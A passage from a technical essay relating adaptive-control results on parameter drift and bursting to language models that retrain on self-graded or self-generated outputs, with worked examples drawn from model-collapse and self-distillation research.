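If the output stays slightly above 1, $p$ rises and $q$ falls by nearly the same amount. This brings the pair back to the line $q = p - 0.2$, so the law corrects any mistake that shows up as a steady error. Movement along the line is another matter, because there $p$ and $q$ rise or fall together. Adding the two changes gives

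$$\text{change in } (p+q) = \frac{\gamma\, e(k)\, e(k+1)}{1+y(k)^2}$$

When errors are small this product is tiny, but it can keep the same sign for a long time. A slowly varying disturbance keeps successive errors on the same side of the target, so the product is usually positive and $p$ slowly rises. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a slow ripple of 0.05 in the output, $p$ rises by about 0.00003 per step, so it takes roughly 30,000 steps to go from 1.2 to the edge of stability. At this speed of adaptation the edge is at 2.15, because the adjustments themselves add a little to the oscillation. The drift depends on the kind of disturbance as well as its size. Noise that is independent from one step to the next tends to pull $p$ back towards 1.2, because it provides some excitation.

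Past the edge, the output swings above and below its target of 1, and each deviation is larger than the one before. Successive errors now have opposite signs, so their product is negative and the same law lowers $p$, at a rate that grows with the square of the size of the swing.

The swings also supply the information that was missing. Suppose $p = 2.2$, $q = 2.0$, and the output alternates between 1.5 and 0.5. The best pair is $p = 1.2$ and $q = 1.0$, which brings the output to the target in a single step. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the amounts by which the current gains exceed these values. The error after an output of $y$ is then $-Py + Q$. As long as the output rested at 1, measurements could show only that $Q - P = 0$. The oscillation gives two different equations:

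$$-1.5P + Q = -0.5, \qquad -0.5P + Q = 0.5$$

Their only solution is $P = Q = 1$, which identifies both gains exactly. The excitation level over two steps is zero at rest, about 0.0001 for swings of 0.01, and about 0.23 for swings of 0.5. The disturbance hasn't grown with the swings, so it now has little influence on the estimates. Gradient descent needs more than two measurements to use this information, but it moves the gains back into the stable range and the swings die out. This recovery depends on fresh measurements from the real plant, which a collapsed language model that trains only on its own text doesn't get.

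Once the output is back at 1, the extra information stops. The burst improves the estimates but doesn't remove the cause of the drift. In Annaswamy and Fradkov's version of the example, the gains settle at a new pair of constants, which may not be the true ones, and the drift can start again.

Anderson's remedy for bursts was to feed in signals with many frequencies. A reviewer of his paper objected in print that bursts don't occur with the algorithms in a 1981 book by Fomin, Fradkov and Yakubovich. This may be because Yakubovich's methods include a dead zone. If so, the objection is fair when the plant doesn't change and the disturbances have a known limit, but a later result by Tsakalis shows that it isn't fair in general.

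### Bursts with a weak command

A constant target is persistently exciting if there is only one gain to learn. Bursts can still happen in that case if the disturbance is too large relative to the target. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, considers a plant $y(t+1) = \theta_0 y(t) + a + u(t)$ whose controller leaves the constant $a$ out of its model. With $y_0$ as the target and $\hat\theta$ as the estimate of $\theta_0$, the controller applies $u(t) = -\hat\theta\,y(t) + y_0$. The system can come to rest only at

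$$y = y_0, \qquad \hat\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{a}{y_0}$$

The controller compensates for the missing constant by distorting its one gain, so the output is exactly right even though the parameter is wrong. Under slow adaptation, each step multiplies a deviation by about $-a/y_0$. In one of his cases, $\theta_0 = 1.5$, $y_0 = 1$ and $a = 0.9$, so the estimate settles at 2.4 and deviations shrink by only a tenth per step. By his equations, the resting point becomes unstable when $a$ exceeds about 0.955. This limit is close to $a = y_0$, which agrees with Narendra and Annaswamy's requirement that the command outweigh the disturbance. In his simulation of an unstable case, bursts recur over 2,000 steps.

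España and Praly (1993), in *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems*, analysed almost the same system mathematically and divided the cycle into stages. The estimate drifts slowly out of the stable range. Then, very quickly, the output grows very large, this pushes the estimate back, and the output settles. They argue that the estimate recovers because the disturbance becomes negligible compared with the output during a burst. They also use the example to correct Anderson's explanation, since bursts can continue under a persistently exciting command if it has too little energy. Leakage and dead zones can also fail to stop the bursts if their settings are badly chosen.

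Åström also describes how sensor noise can cause failure without drift. The noise enters the gains through the adaptation law, and the gains multiply the signals, so the plant behaves like a system with random coefficients. In his simplest example, the state would decay towards zero at a rate of 1 without noise. With noise in the coefficient, large excursions are far more common than under a bell curve. If the intensity of that noise exceeds 2, the variance grows without limit even though the average still decays to zero, so an engineer who tracked only the average would miss the danger here too.

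### Tsakalis's lower bound

*Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) argues that bursts are caused by the goal of the estimation rather than by a poor adaptation law, and proves it for a wide class of algorithms. The measured output is $y = \phi^{T}\theta^* + d$, where the disturbance $d$ never exceeds a bound $\delta$. The designer knows that the true parameters $\theta^*$ lie in some set $M$, and the algorithm keeps its estimates there. The main assumption, which sounds like a basic requirement, is that if the data are persistently exciting and fit some constant parameters in $M$ exactly, the estimates converge to those parameters.

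For every such algorithm, however small $\delta$ is, some bounded input and some allowed disturbance make the prediction error return again and again to

$$\|\phi\|_{\max}\ \max_{\theta \in M} |\theta - \theta^*| \ +\ \delta$$

Here $\|\phi\|_{\max}$ is the largest size the regressor reaches. As $\delta$ shrinks to zero, the error approaches a nonzero value that depends only on the size of the signals and the range of possible parameters.

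The proof constructs the burst in two phases. In the quiet phase, pick the point $\theta_0$ in $M$ that is furthest from the truth. Choose a varied regressor so weak that $\phi^{T}(\theta_0 - \theta^*)$ never exceeds $\delta$, and let the disturbance equal exactly that quantity. The output becomes

$$y = \phi^{T}\theta^* + \phi^{T}(\theta_0 - \theta^*) = \phi^{T}\theta_0$$

A plant with parameters $\theta_0$ would produce the same data without any disturbance. By assumption, the estimates converge to $\theta_0$, and the prediction error goes to zero. In the second phase, the regressor rises to full strength in the direction of $\theta_0 - \theta^*$ and the disturbance changes to $-\delta$. The error immediately takes the value in the formula. Returning to weak signals starts the cycle again.

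In a one-parameter example, the true value is 1, the known range is 0 to 10, and the largest input is 1. A disturbance of at most 0.01 can push the estimate to 10 if the input stays below about 0.0011, because the resulting prediction error, nine times the input, is then no larger than the disturbance. When the input returns to 1, the algorithm predicts 10 but the measured output is 0.99, so the error is 9.01. If the disturbance is a hundred times smaller, the input must be a hundred times weaker during the quiet phase to cause this failure, but the error is still 9.0001. Narrowing the known range to 0–2 reduces the error far more, to about 1.

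The regressor in the quiet phase satisfies the definition of persistent excitation, but only at a level that the disturbance can match. The bound describes the worst case, in which the input and the disturbance combine in the most harmful way, so it doesn't show how often bursts occur in ordinary use. But it does mean that no algorithm in this class can be guaranteed to avoid bursts unless the designer restricts the inputs.

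Tsakalis gets a similar result without any disturbance if the true parameters can change slowly. While the regressor is zero, the plant can change without affecting any measurement. When the signals return, the estimate is out of date, and the error may be as large as the width of $M$ allows. A dead zone does not protect against this, because there was no error to react to.

His simulation shows this failure with a plant that never changes. For 85 time units the command was weak, and a disturbance pushed the output towards zero, as strong feedback would. The controller learned to counteract that push. The disturbance then stopped, the command rose to 1 for 15 time units, and the learned gain made the loop unstable. Large bursts appeared each time this cycle repeated, even though projection kept the gains inside a fixed region. A dead zone made the bursts much smaller but left an error of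 nearly 2 while the command was large.

The best results came from shrinking the region itself. A second estimator tracked which parameters were still consistent with all the measurements and a known bound on the noise, and projection confined the gains to those. Measurements from the first burst permanently narrowed this set, so the gains could no longer drift far, and the error went to zero whenever the disturbance was absent. This works only for a plant that doesn't change. If the noise exceeds its assumed bound, the estimator can be left with no consistent parameters and have to start over.

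### Redesigning a controller from its own data

Engineers sometimes adjust a controller in rounds rather than continuously. They run one controller for a while, fit a model of the plant to the recorded data, design a better controller for that model, install it, and repeat. Anderson warned in 2005 that a fitted model is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so a change that improves performance on the model may destabilise the plant.

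Two plants can respond almost identically at a gain of 1 even though only one of them is stable at a gain of 100. Suppose plant A has a single lag of one second, and plant B has the same lag plus two more of 0.025 seconds each. The controller multiplies the gap between the target and the output by the gain. If the target jumps from 0 to 1 at a gain of 1, both outputs rise to 0.5 and never differ by more than about 0.04. An engineer with slightly noisy data would reasonably choose the simpler model, A. Under that model, a gain of 100 would bring the output to 0.99 quickly and without overshoot, but if the plant is actually B, the system is unstable at any gain above 84.

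The reverse can happen too. Let plant C be a pure accumulator, whose output rises at a rate equal to its input. At a gain of 100, A and C settle at 0.99 and 1.00 and respond at almost the same speed, but at a gain of 1 they settle at 0.5 and 1. A good fit under the current controller is therefore weak evidence that a model is right under a very different one.

More rounds don't necessarily correct such a mistake. Annaswamy and Fradkov cite a 1985 proof that, in a common class of noisy systems, least-squares estimates can converge to false values with positive probability while the controller acts on them. A wrong model can persist if its predictions are correct under the controller based on it, because no measurement then contradicts it.

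Small changes reduce the risk by exposing errors in the model before they become dangerous. If the engineer raises the gain on plant B in stages and stops at 40, the loop is still stable, but the output oscillates about five times a second, with each cycle about a third the size of the one before. Model A predicts no oscillation. The new data reveal the missing lags, and a model that includes them will show that a gain of 100 is unsafe. This works only if the engineer refits the model after each change and keeps the steps small enough, since going from 1 to 100 in one step would give no warning.

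A certified change is one that has been proved stable before it is installed. The engineer needs an upper bound, at each frequency, on the model's error as a fraction of its predicted response. The engineer then multiplies this bound by the predicted response of the new closed loop, and if the product is below 1 at every frequency, the real loop will be stable. For model A and the lags of plant B, the largest product is 0.81 at a gain of 40, so the change is safe. At a gain of 100 it is 1.03, so the test cannot certify the change. The test can reject some controllers that would have worked. It also relies on a valid bound on the model's error at high frequencies, where data from a slow controller contain little information.

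Other certificates cover a whole range of possible parameters while adaptation continues. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) proves that a system stays within its safety limits for all bounded parameter errors, without persistent excitation. In one simulation at nearly constant velocity, the system stayed safe even though the parameter estimates never converged. In another, steering around an obstacle on a curved path provided enough excitation for the estimates to converge. When the initial estimates are worse, the larger parameter error lets the system come closer to the safety limit.

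## Which control results carry over to language models

Control engineers proved their guarantees for machines with a physical plant, a target and a sensor. A language model that grades its own answers has none of these in the usual sense, so the theorems don't apply to it directly. The reasoning behind parameter drift is more general, and it rests on four premises:

1. The model shapes the signal it trains on.
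2. Some changes to the weights make the answers worse without lowering the model's own scores.
3. A small, steady bias pushes the weights in those directions.
4. Nothing outside the loop pushes them back.

If all four premises hold, errors can grow while the self-scores stay high or even improve, as in the jacket example. How often this happens in real training depends on how well they hold there.

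### Testing the premises

In a closed loop, the model shapes its own training signal by definition, but real loops are rarely fully closed. Even the Llama 2 experiment relied on two outside models. A model influences its own training most when it is the only grader.

Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, found direct evidence that a model can get worse while its own measure of success improves. They studied models that keep adjusting some of their weights while in use. They let two identical copies process the same model-written passage and kept the resulting weight update in only one of them. That copy predicted the model-written passage better and the next human-written passage worse. No answers were graded in this experiment, but the training loss on the model's own text served as a self-score. Larger weight changes did not necessarily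 mean more damage. A loop that badly harmed the model moved its weights by about 0.9%, while learning from real text moved them by 1.8% and improved the model.

A steady bias can come from the judge or from the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more predictable when low and more random when high. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) uses control theory to analyse a model that keeps adding its outputs to its training data. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered, its average behaviour stays the same, but nothing restores it after a disturbance. This resembles a marginally stable system, which an arbitrarily small disturbance can destabilise. At lower temperatures a few outputs eventually crowd out the rest, and at higher ones the surviving outputs become about equally likely.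 Only a sufficient supply of outside data prevents either outcome.

To estimate the speed roughly, suppose each round replaces the training data with samples drawn at a temperature of 0.8, and the model learns them perfectly. Each round then raises the odds of the more common answer to the power 1.25. An answer that starts at 60% reaches 78% after five rounds and 98% after ten, whether it is \$75 or \$80.

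Random errors alone can also do harm. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that repeatedly fitting a linear model to only its latest outputs makes its parameters diverge with probability one. If the loop keeps all its old data, the test error stays bounded. When only the latest outputs are used and each round adds an independent error of variance $s^2$, the variance after $n$ rounds is $ns^2$. When all the data is kept, the error from round $k$ has a weight of only $1/(k+1)$, so the total variance stays below $0.65\,s^2$ however many rounds are run. The evidence on bias in a self-judge is weaker. The doubling of answer length in the Llama 2 experiment is consistent with a steady preference for long answers, but the experiment didn't isolate that cause.

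Developers can most easily break the argument at its last premise, by supplying something that pulls the model back. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, calculates how much outside data this takes, in a simplified setting without grading or sampling noise. Let $P^*$ be the distribution of real text, $P_t$ the model's distribution after $t$ rounds, and $\lambda_t$ the share of model-made text in the next round's training data. Then

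$$P_{t+1} - P^* = \lambda_t\,(P_t - P^*)$$

Without outside text, $\lambda_t = 1$ and the model keeps whatever errors it has. With 5% outside text in every round, 8% of the initial error remains after 50 rounds. The outside share can shrink over time and still eventually remove the whole error, as long as the shares add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, while shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on do not and leave half of the initial error.

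Keeping old data protects the model from random errors, but it also slows the correction of its initial mistakes. If a tenth of the new text is real, a model that trains only on the latest mixture halves its error in about seven rounds. If the developer instead adds everything to a growing pool, each further halving takes about a thousand times as many rounds as the one before.

Hardt also proves that a penalty on large predictions can stabilise retraining when the model strongly influences its own data. Retraining then settles in the direction of the part of the signal that doesn't depend on the model. That part could be the truth, but it could equally be a judge's fixed bias toward long answers. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the related point that the exact share of outside data matters less than whether the evaluators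 remain subject to constraints the model doesn't regenerate itself.

### How far the formal bridge reaches

Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, studies neural networks inside control loops. He trained a small network on gentle movements of a simulated oscillator and then used it to help control larger ones. The network's actions pushed the oscillator into states the training data had not covered. With the network frozen, the system diverged in 64 of 100 runs. In the other 36, the mean squared tracking error was 0.12, compared with 0.004 when the network kept learning in small, limited steps. Lippi writes that in a language model "the mechanism remains identical", but offers no proof or experiment for that case.

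Galatolo and Lippi (2026) supply proofs for physical plants in a follow-up, *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator*. They define an equilibrium as a set of weights at which the average training gradient is zero on the data those weights produce. They give conditions under which an equilibrium exists, is unique and attracts nearby states at small learning rates. They verify every condition in only one example, where only the network's output weights adapt.

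The simplest language-model loop falls outside the stability theorem. If a model with weights $\theta$ trains on its own ungraded outputs, its average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

When a model trains on its own ungraded outputs, the expected gradient is zero for every $\theta$, because probabilities always add up to one. Every set of weights is therefore an equilibrium, good or bad, and none attracts nearby weights. Grading makes the gradient nonzero, but the theory does not guarantee that the model gives correct answers at the resulting equilibrium.

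Adaptive control and machine learning are most firmly linked in their update rules. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues, 2019) formally derives the match between leakage and the penalty on large weights. It also pairs the dead zone with early stopping, which ends training when the error on separate validation data starts to rise. This second match is looser, because a dead zone requires a known bound on the disturbance, while early stopping requires separate data. Self-grading provides neither the bound nor the data.

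| In adaptive control | In a language-model loop | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Penalty on squared weights | Proved |
| Disturbance | Biased sampling | Proved in an idealised model |
| Disturbance | Judge bias | Analogy |
| Enough excitation | Enough outside data | Proved in an idealised model |
| Varied excitation | Varied outside data | Analogy |
| Parameter changes that the error doesn't reveal | Updates that fit the model's own text and worsen prediction of real text | Measured |
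| Controller change | Policy update (replacing the model with its retrained version) | Analogy |

The last analogy is useful even without a proof, because a judge, like a plant model, can become unreliable after the change.

### Receivers that learn from their own decisions

Telephone engineers in the 1960s built something closer to a self-grading model. A phone line smears each pulse into its neighbours, so the receiver uses a filter, called an equalizer, to undo the smearing. At first, the receiver adjusted its filter using known test pulses from the sender. *Techniques for Adaptive Equalization of Digital Communication Systems* (Lucky, 1966) describes a filter that keeps adjusting during the transmission itself. The receiver rounds each incoming voltage to the nearest permitted level and adjusts the filter to reduce the difference, as if the rounded value were correct. Engineers call this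 decision-directed adaptation.

The method tolerates many wrong decisions because each adjustment can use an average over a thousand or more symbols. If the signal has two levels and a share $p$ of the decisions is wrong at random, each wrong decision cancels a right one, so the average correction keeps $1-2p$ of its strength. That is 80% at an error rate of 10%, 50% at 25% and zero at 50%. Lucky reported that the system worked well at error rates around 10% and would break down as the rate rose further. Lender (1970), in *Decision-Directed Digital Adaptive Equalization Technique for High-Speed Data Transmission*, reported a design that could start from 25%. Once the filter begins to improve, its decisions become more reliable, which makes the next adjustments more reliable too. On test lines, Lucky's receiver made about a tenth as many errors on average as one set by test pulses alone.

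Real errors, however, are most common where the filter is worst, so they aren't random. Lucky found that a receiver handling 8 or 16 levels could start from settings from which it would probably not recover in a reasonable time. In one case, the sender used 8 levels but the receiver settled on a stable pattern of 16, with every true level split in two. He therefore advised against starting such systems without a set-up period. *Analysis of Decision-Directed Equalizer Convergence* (1980) also warns that when early decisions are unreliable, the filter may not reach the correct settings.

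Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a detector that used its own output in place of a teacher, an early form of self-training. The detector converged to the best possible one for its unknown pattern only when it had a teacher, but in practical cases it performed almost as well without one.

Both machines kept receiving signals from outside, which gave them an advantage over a language model that trains on its own text. The variety of those signals also mattered, because if the sender repeats a short pattern, Lucky's filter adapts only to that pattern. If the line changes while the pattern is repeating, the filter can end up with wrong settings that cause no visible trouble until the data vary again.

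### Objections to the comparison

A self-grading loop has no reference signal and no fixed plant, the system that a controller acts on. Stability proofs from control theory depend on assumptions about the plant, which is a good reason not to apply them here. Drift is still a concern because the loop also lacks the independent information that a plant provides. A plant follows its own laws regardless of the controller's model of it, so its response eventually reveals the controller's mistakes.

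Language models also retrain for only a few rounds. The water tank took nearly 13,000 time units to reach the edge of stability, while the Llama 2 experiment had two self-graded rounds. But one round of training can change a model a great deal. In the jacket example, the first round doubled the frequency of the wrong answer. These loops are more like an engineer redesigning a controller in rounds, where one large step can fail without warning.

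The objection about the number of parameters is stronger. The first self-graded round on Llama 2 used 3,964 preference pairs to train 70 billion weights, or about 18 million weights per pair. That is too little data to determine every weight, so persistent excitation in the strict sense is impossible, and the theorems about how much excitation is enough don't apply. Many of the weight changes that the data leaves undetermined are harmless, though, because they don't alter any answers. Developers need outside data that covers the kinds of answers people will ask for. A network's size doesn't protect it from drift either. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) notes that the weights of neural controllers can drift to very large values when excitation is missing.

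### Why a collapsing model may not recover

In Anderson's example of bursting, the growing swings supplied the information that ended the burst. A failing language model may instead produce less informative output. When Luo and colleagues let a small model keep learning from its own text, the text became almost entirely repetitive. Their measure of repeated four-token sequences reached 0.99, compared with 0.02 when the model generated text without learning from it. Such text covers very few situations, so even perfect grading of it would reveal little about the rest of the model's behaviour. Each further update also did more harm the longer the model had been in the loop.

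Variety alone wouldn't solve this. At high temperatures, the loop that Marchi and colleagues analysed ends up producing varied outputs that contain none of the model's original knowledge. The swings in a burst are informative because a real plant produces them, whereas the text in this loop comes only from the model.

A self-grading model is usually better off than one that trains on its own unprompted text, because its questions come from outside and stay varied even as its answers deteriorate. Developers can also notice gibberish and restore an earlier version, but this works only for conspicuous failures, and a model that has settled on \$80 still writes fluent answers. Annaswamy and Fradkov credit Feldbaum with the 1960 idea that a controller must probe the system it controls to learn about it, as well as act cautiously. For a language model, a suitable probe would be a question whose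 answer the developers already know.

### Four predictions

If the control argument applies to language models, experiments should show the following:

1. **Damage appears late.** Accuracy by an oracle should hold up for a while and then fall, while the self-scores stay high. Experiments of one or two rounds could miss the fall. Harm that is greatest at the start and then fades would count against the argument.
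2. **Outside data works best spread out.** Persistent excitation requires information in every window, because drift can resume in any gap. Hardt's formula favours the opposite. Ten rounds with 10% outside text leave 35% of the initial error, while one round of purely outside text removes all of it. Spreading the data out should win only if one dose corrects just part of an error, or if errors grow faster once they are large.
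3. **Freezing the judge or the generator removes most of the amplification.** A frozen generator can't pass new errors into the next round's text, and a frozen judge can't deteriorate along with the answers. A frozen judge can still be wrong, however, and would then keep pushing the answers the wrong way, so the prediction is safer for the generator.
4. **There is a threshold in judge accuracy.** Above it, each round should make the next round's grades more reliable, and below it, less. If the judge's errors were random, the threshold for choosing between two answers would be 50%. Errors that the judge shares with the generator aren't random, so a judge that is right on most questions could still make the model worse on the rest.

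## What happens when a model retrains on its own outputs without grading them

A loop without grading has no self-judge that could favour a wrong answer, but nothing in it favours the right one either. Each round makes a new copy of the model, and the copies can differ from the original in two ways. Research on self-distillation has mostly asked why copying can improve a model, and research on model collapse has asked why it can ruin one. Both study the same recursion. Let $z_t$ be one feature of what the model has learned after $t$ rounds, such as a coefficient in a regression. Then

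$$z_{t+1} = a\,z_t + \xi_t$$

where $a$ is the share of the feature that survives a refit and $\xi_t$ is the random error that the round adds. In theories of self-distillation, the new model learns from the old model's full predictions, for example "80% for \$75 and 20% for \$80". This adds no random error, but the refit usually shrinks the feature, so $a$ is below 1. In the simplest theories of collapse, $a$ equals 1, but the new model sees only a sample of the old model's answers, and the luck of the draw adds an error.

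### How refitting shrinks what a model has learned

Ridge regression fits a model to data while penalising large coefficients. Let $s$ measure how strongly the data vary in one direction, and let $c$ be the strength of the penalty. If the labels have a component of size $z$ in that direction, the fit chooses the prediction $f$ that minimises

$$(f-z)^2 + \frac{c}{s}\,f^2$$

The penalty weighs more when $s$ is small, because a weak direction needs a larger coefficient to produce the same prediction. The solution is $f = \frac{s}{s+c}\,z$. If $f$ then serves as the label for the next round, the same factor applies again, so after $t$ rounds

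$$z_t = \Big(\frac{s}{s+c}\Big)^t z_0$$

With a penalty of 1, a component with $s=9$ keeps 90% of its size each round, so 35% is left after ten rounds. A component with $s=1$ keeps half its size each round, so 0.1% is left after ten.

This helps when most of the noise lies in weak directions. Suppose the truth is a single component of size 1 with a factor of 0.9, and the labels also contain noise of total squared size 1, spread over directions with a factor of 0.5.

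| Number of fits | Squared error from lost signal | Squared error from remaining noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.260 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.099 |
| 3 | 0.073 | 0.016 | 0.089 |
| 5 | 0.168 | 0.001 | 0.169 |
| 10 | 0.424 | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The first fit is ordinary training, so the best model here, the third fit, comes after two rounds of self-distillation. By the tenth fit, the total error is higher than after ordinary training. Retraining would have removed a real detail in a weak direction as fast as it removed the noise.

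Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, gave the first theoretical analysis of this effect. They fix the training error allowed in each round and let the penalty vary. As the labels shrink, the penalty needed to reach that error grows, so the shrinkage speeds up. Eventually a model that predicts zero everywhere is within the allowed error, and every later round returns zero. If the labels are initially $R$ times as large as the allowed error, and the strongest direction is $\kappa$ times as strong as the weakest, they prove that this takes at least $(R-1)/\kappa$ rounds. With $R=10$ and $\kappa=3$, the bound is three rounds. If the allowed error is zero, the fit reproduces its labels and the model never changes.

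The researchers tested the prediction on image classifiers, running ten chains of more than ten rounds each for every setting. Accuracy on test images first rose and then fell, while accuracy on the original training labels dropped. Stopping ordinary training early did not have the same effect. Networks stopped at the same training loss as the distilled ones had different test accuracy. The matching rise and fall is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that shrinkage was the cause, because the theory strictly covers only regression and, at best, very wide networks.

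Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, found the same shrinkage without a penalty in a linear model with more parameters than examples. In each round, the old model labels new inputs and the new model fits those labels exactly. The examples can't determine every parameter, and the fit sets the undetermined part to zero. The surplus of parameters therefore replaces the penalty $c$. If there are $1+\tau$ parameters per example, the signal keeps a share $s/(s+\tau)$ per round, where $s$ is now the strength of its direction relative to the others. With twice as many parameters as examples, $\tau$ is 1, and the variance from the original noise halves each round. Wu and colleagues prove that the error can fall and then rise only if the data vary more along the signal than elsewhere, and they give a way to estimate the best stopping round from the data.

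Language models also have far more weights than a round of training has examples, but each round usually starts from the previous weights. In a linear model, gradient descent doesn't change the part of the weights that the examples leave undetermined, so continued training would keep what fitting from scratch erases.

### Mixing in the original labels

The designer can slow the shrinkage by keeping some of the original labels. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of each round's target comes from them and the rest from the model's predictions:

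$$z_{t+1} = \frac{s}{s+c}\,\big[\alpha z_0 + (1-\alpha) z_t\big]$$

This settles at

$$z_\infty = \frac{s}{s + c/\alpha}\,z_0$$

Endless rounds therefore give the same result as a single fit with a stronger penalty. *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance* (Borup and Andersen, 2021) proves this in a more general setting. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the penalty is ten times as strong. The component with $s=9$ settles at 47% of its original size and the one with $s=1$ at 9%, whereas both would shrink to zero without the original labels.

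Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, let the designer choose a different mixture in each round. With the best choices, more rounds never increase the error. This is partly true by construction, because the designer can always choose a mixture that makes an extra round do nothing. More surprisingly, in favourable cases several rounds can reduce the error, compared with a single round, by a factor proportional to the number of independent directions in the data. On real regression datasets, the error fell by up to 47%. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) proves a similar guarantee that extra rounds do no harm when the mixture is optimal.

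These results don't contradict the decline that Mobahi and colleagues found, because the designer now supplies outside data. The designer includes the original labels in every round and chooses the mixture by checking predictions against known answers.

### Random error from sampled outputs

A language model usually retrains on sampled text, which contains only part of what the model could have written. The simplest example is a bell curve. Draw $n$ samples from it, fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, draw $n$ samples from the new curve, and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. The samples lie closer to that mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is on average too small by a factor of $1-1/n$. After $t$ rounds,

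$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)^t \sigma_0^2$$

With 100 samples per round, 37% of the variance is left on average after 100 rounds.

Correcting the bias in the variance estimate doesn't stop the variance from shrinking in a typical run. If each fit divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$, the median run keeps only about 36% of its original variance after 100 rounds, compared with about 13% without the correction. The average variance over many runs stays at its original value because growth in a few runs offsets the shrinkage in the others. Once a curve has become very narrow, its samples contain almost no information about how wide the original was.

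*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the spread of the curve vanishes after roughly $n$ rounds. It also shows that, for a model of word frequencies, the time to forget a word is approximately proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. Suppose each round's text is as long as the original and the model only reproduces the frequencies it has seen. A word that misses one round by chance then never returns. After ten rounds, a word that originally occurred once has an 84% chance of being gone. The chance is 18% for a word that occurred ten times and practically zero for one that occurred a hundred times. A real language model generalises across words and contexts, so it doesn't forget in exactly this way, but rare material is still the most likely to be lost.

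Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the problem widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, first released in 2023. They tested the loop on mixtures of bell curves, variational autoencoders (networks that compress data and regenerate it) and language models. Each model trained on the same amount of data, generated by the model before it. They concluded that training indiscriminately on model-generated content causes irreversible defects. The defects are irreversible only within the loop, since a developer who still has the original data can train a new model.

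### Replacing old data or keeping it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* what changes if each round's data are added to the old data instead of replacing them. Their theory uses linear regression without a regularization penalty. The true coefficients are $w^*$, and people supply the first batch of labels. In every later round, the current model labels the same inputs, and fresh random noise is added to each label. A least-squares fit to batch $i$ alone returns the coefficients that produced the labels, plus a random error $e_i$ that has mean zero and is independent of the errors in other rounds.

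If each batch replaces the one before, the errors add up:

$$\hat w_n = \hat w_{n-1} + e_n = w^* + e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n$$

The variances of independent errors add, so the expected squared error after $n$ fits is $n$ times that of one fit. With $d$ coefficients, $T$ examples per batch and noise variance $\sigma^2$, one fit has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2 d/(T-d-1)$.

If the batches accumulate, the fit to the whole pool is the average of the separate fits to the $n$ batches. The average of the first $n-1$ is the previous model, $\hat w_{n-1}$, and the fit to the newest batch is $\hat w_{n-1}+e_n$. Therefore

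$$\hat w_n = \frac{(n-1)\,\hat w_{n-1} + \hat w_{n-1} + e_n}{n} = \hat w_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}$$

The error from round $i$ now has a weight of only $1/i$, and its variance a weight of $1/i^2$. The total is the error of one fit multiplied by

$$1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots + \frac1{n^2} \;<\; \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.645$$

This is the same sum that gave the limit of 0.65 for *Context Collapse*, with the error of the first fit added.

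Accumulation also makes the dataset larger, which could by itself explain the improvement. To separate the two effects, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a dataset that grows just as fast but comes entirely from the latest model. The error of a model trained on this dataset follows $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, which grows like the logarithm of $n$. The table gives the errors as multiples of the error of one fit.

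| Fits | Replace | Growing dataset from the latest model only | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

They then trained small language models from scratch in every round on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data came from other models. A GPT-2 model with 9 million weights started with a loss of 1.82 on held-out stories. At the fourth round, the loss was 2.39 with replacement, 2.18 when the dataset grew each round but came only from the latest model, and 1.74 with accumulation. By the tenth round, the loss with replacement had risen to 2.91. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among, so perplexity rose from 6 to 18. When the models generated text at a temperature of 0.3,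 the loss reached 9.85 with replacement, while with accumulation it was 1.75 at the fourth round. The slight improvement with accumulation may come from longer training, because a larger pool means more training steps.

Damage appeared early in two experiments, which counts against the control argument's prediction of late damage, at least for ungraded loops. With replacement at the normal temperature, the loss rose by about 0.19 per round up to the fourth round and by 0.09 per round after that. In networks that generate the shapes of molecules, most of the damage occurred in the first round of model-made data. In the water tank, feedback kept the visible error small while the gain drifted. An ungraded loop has no such feedback, so a test on real text shows the damage immediately.

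### When keeping the data is not enough

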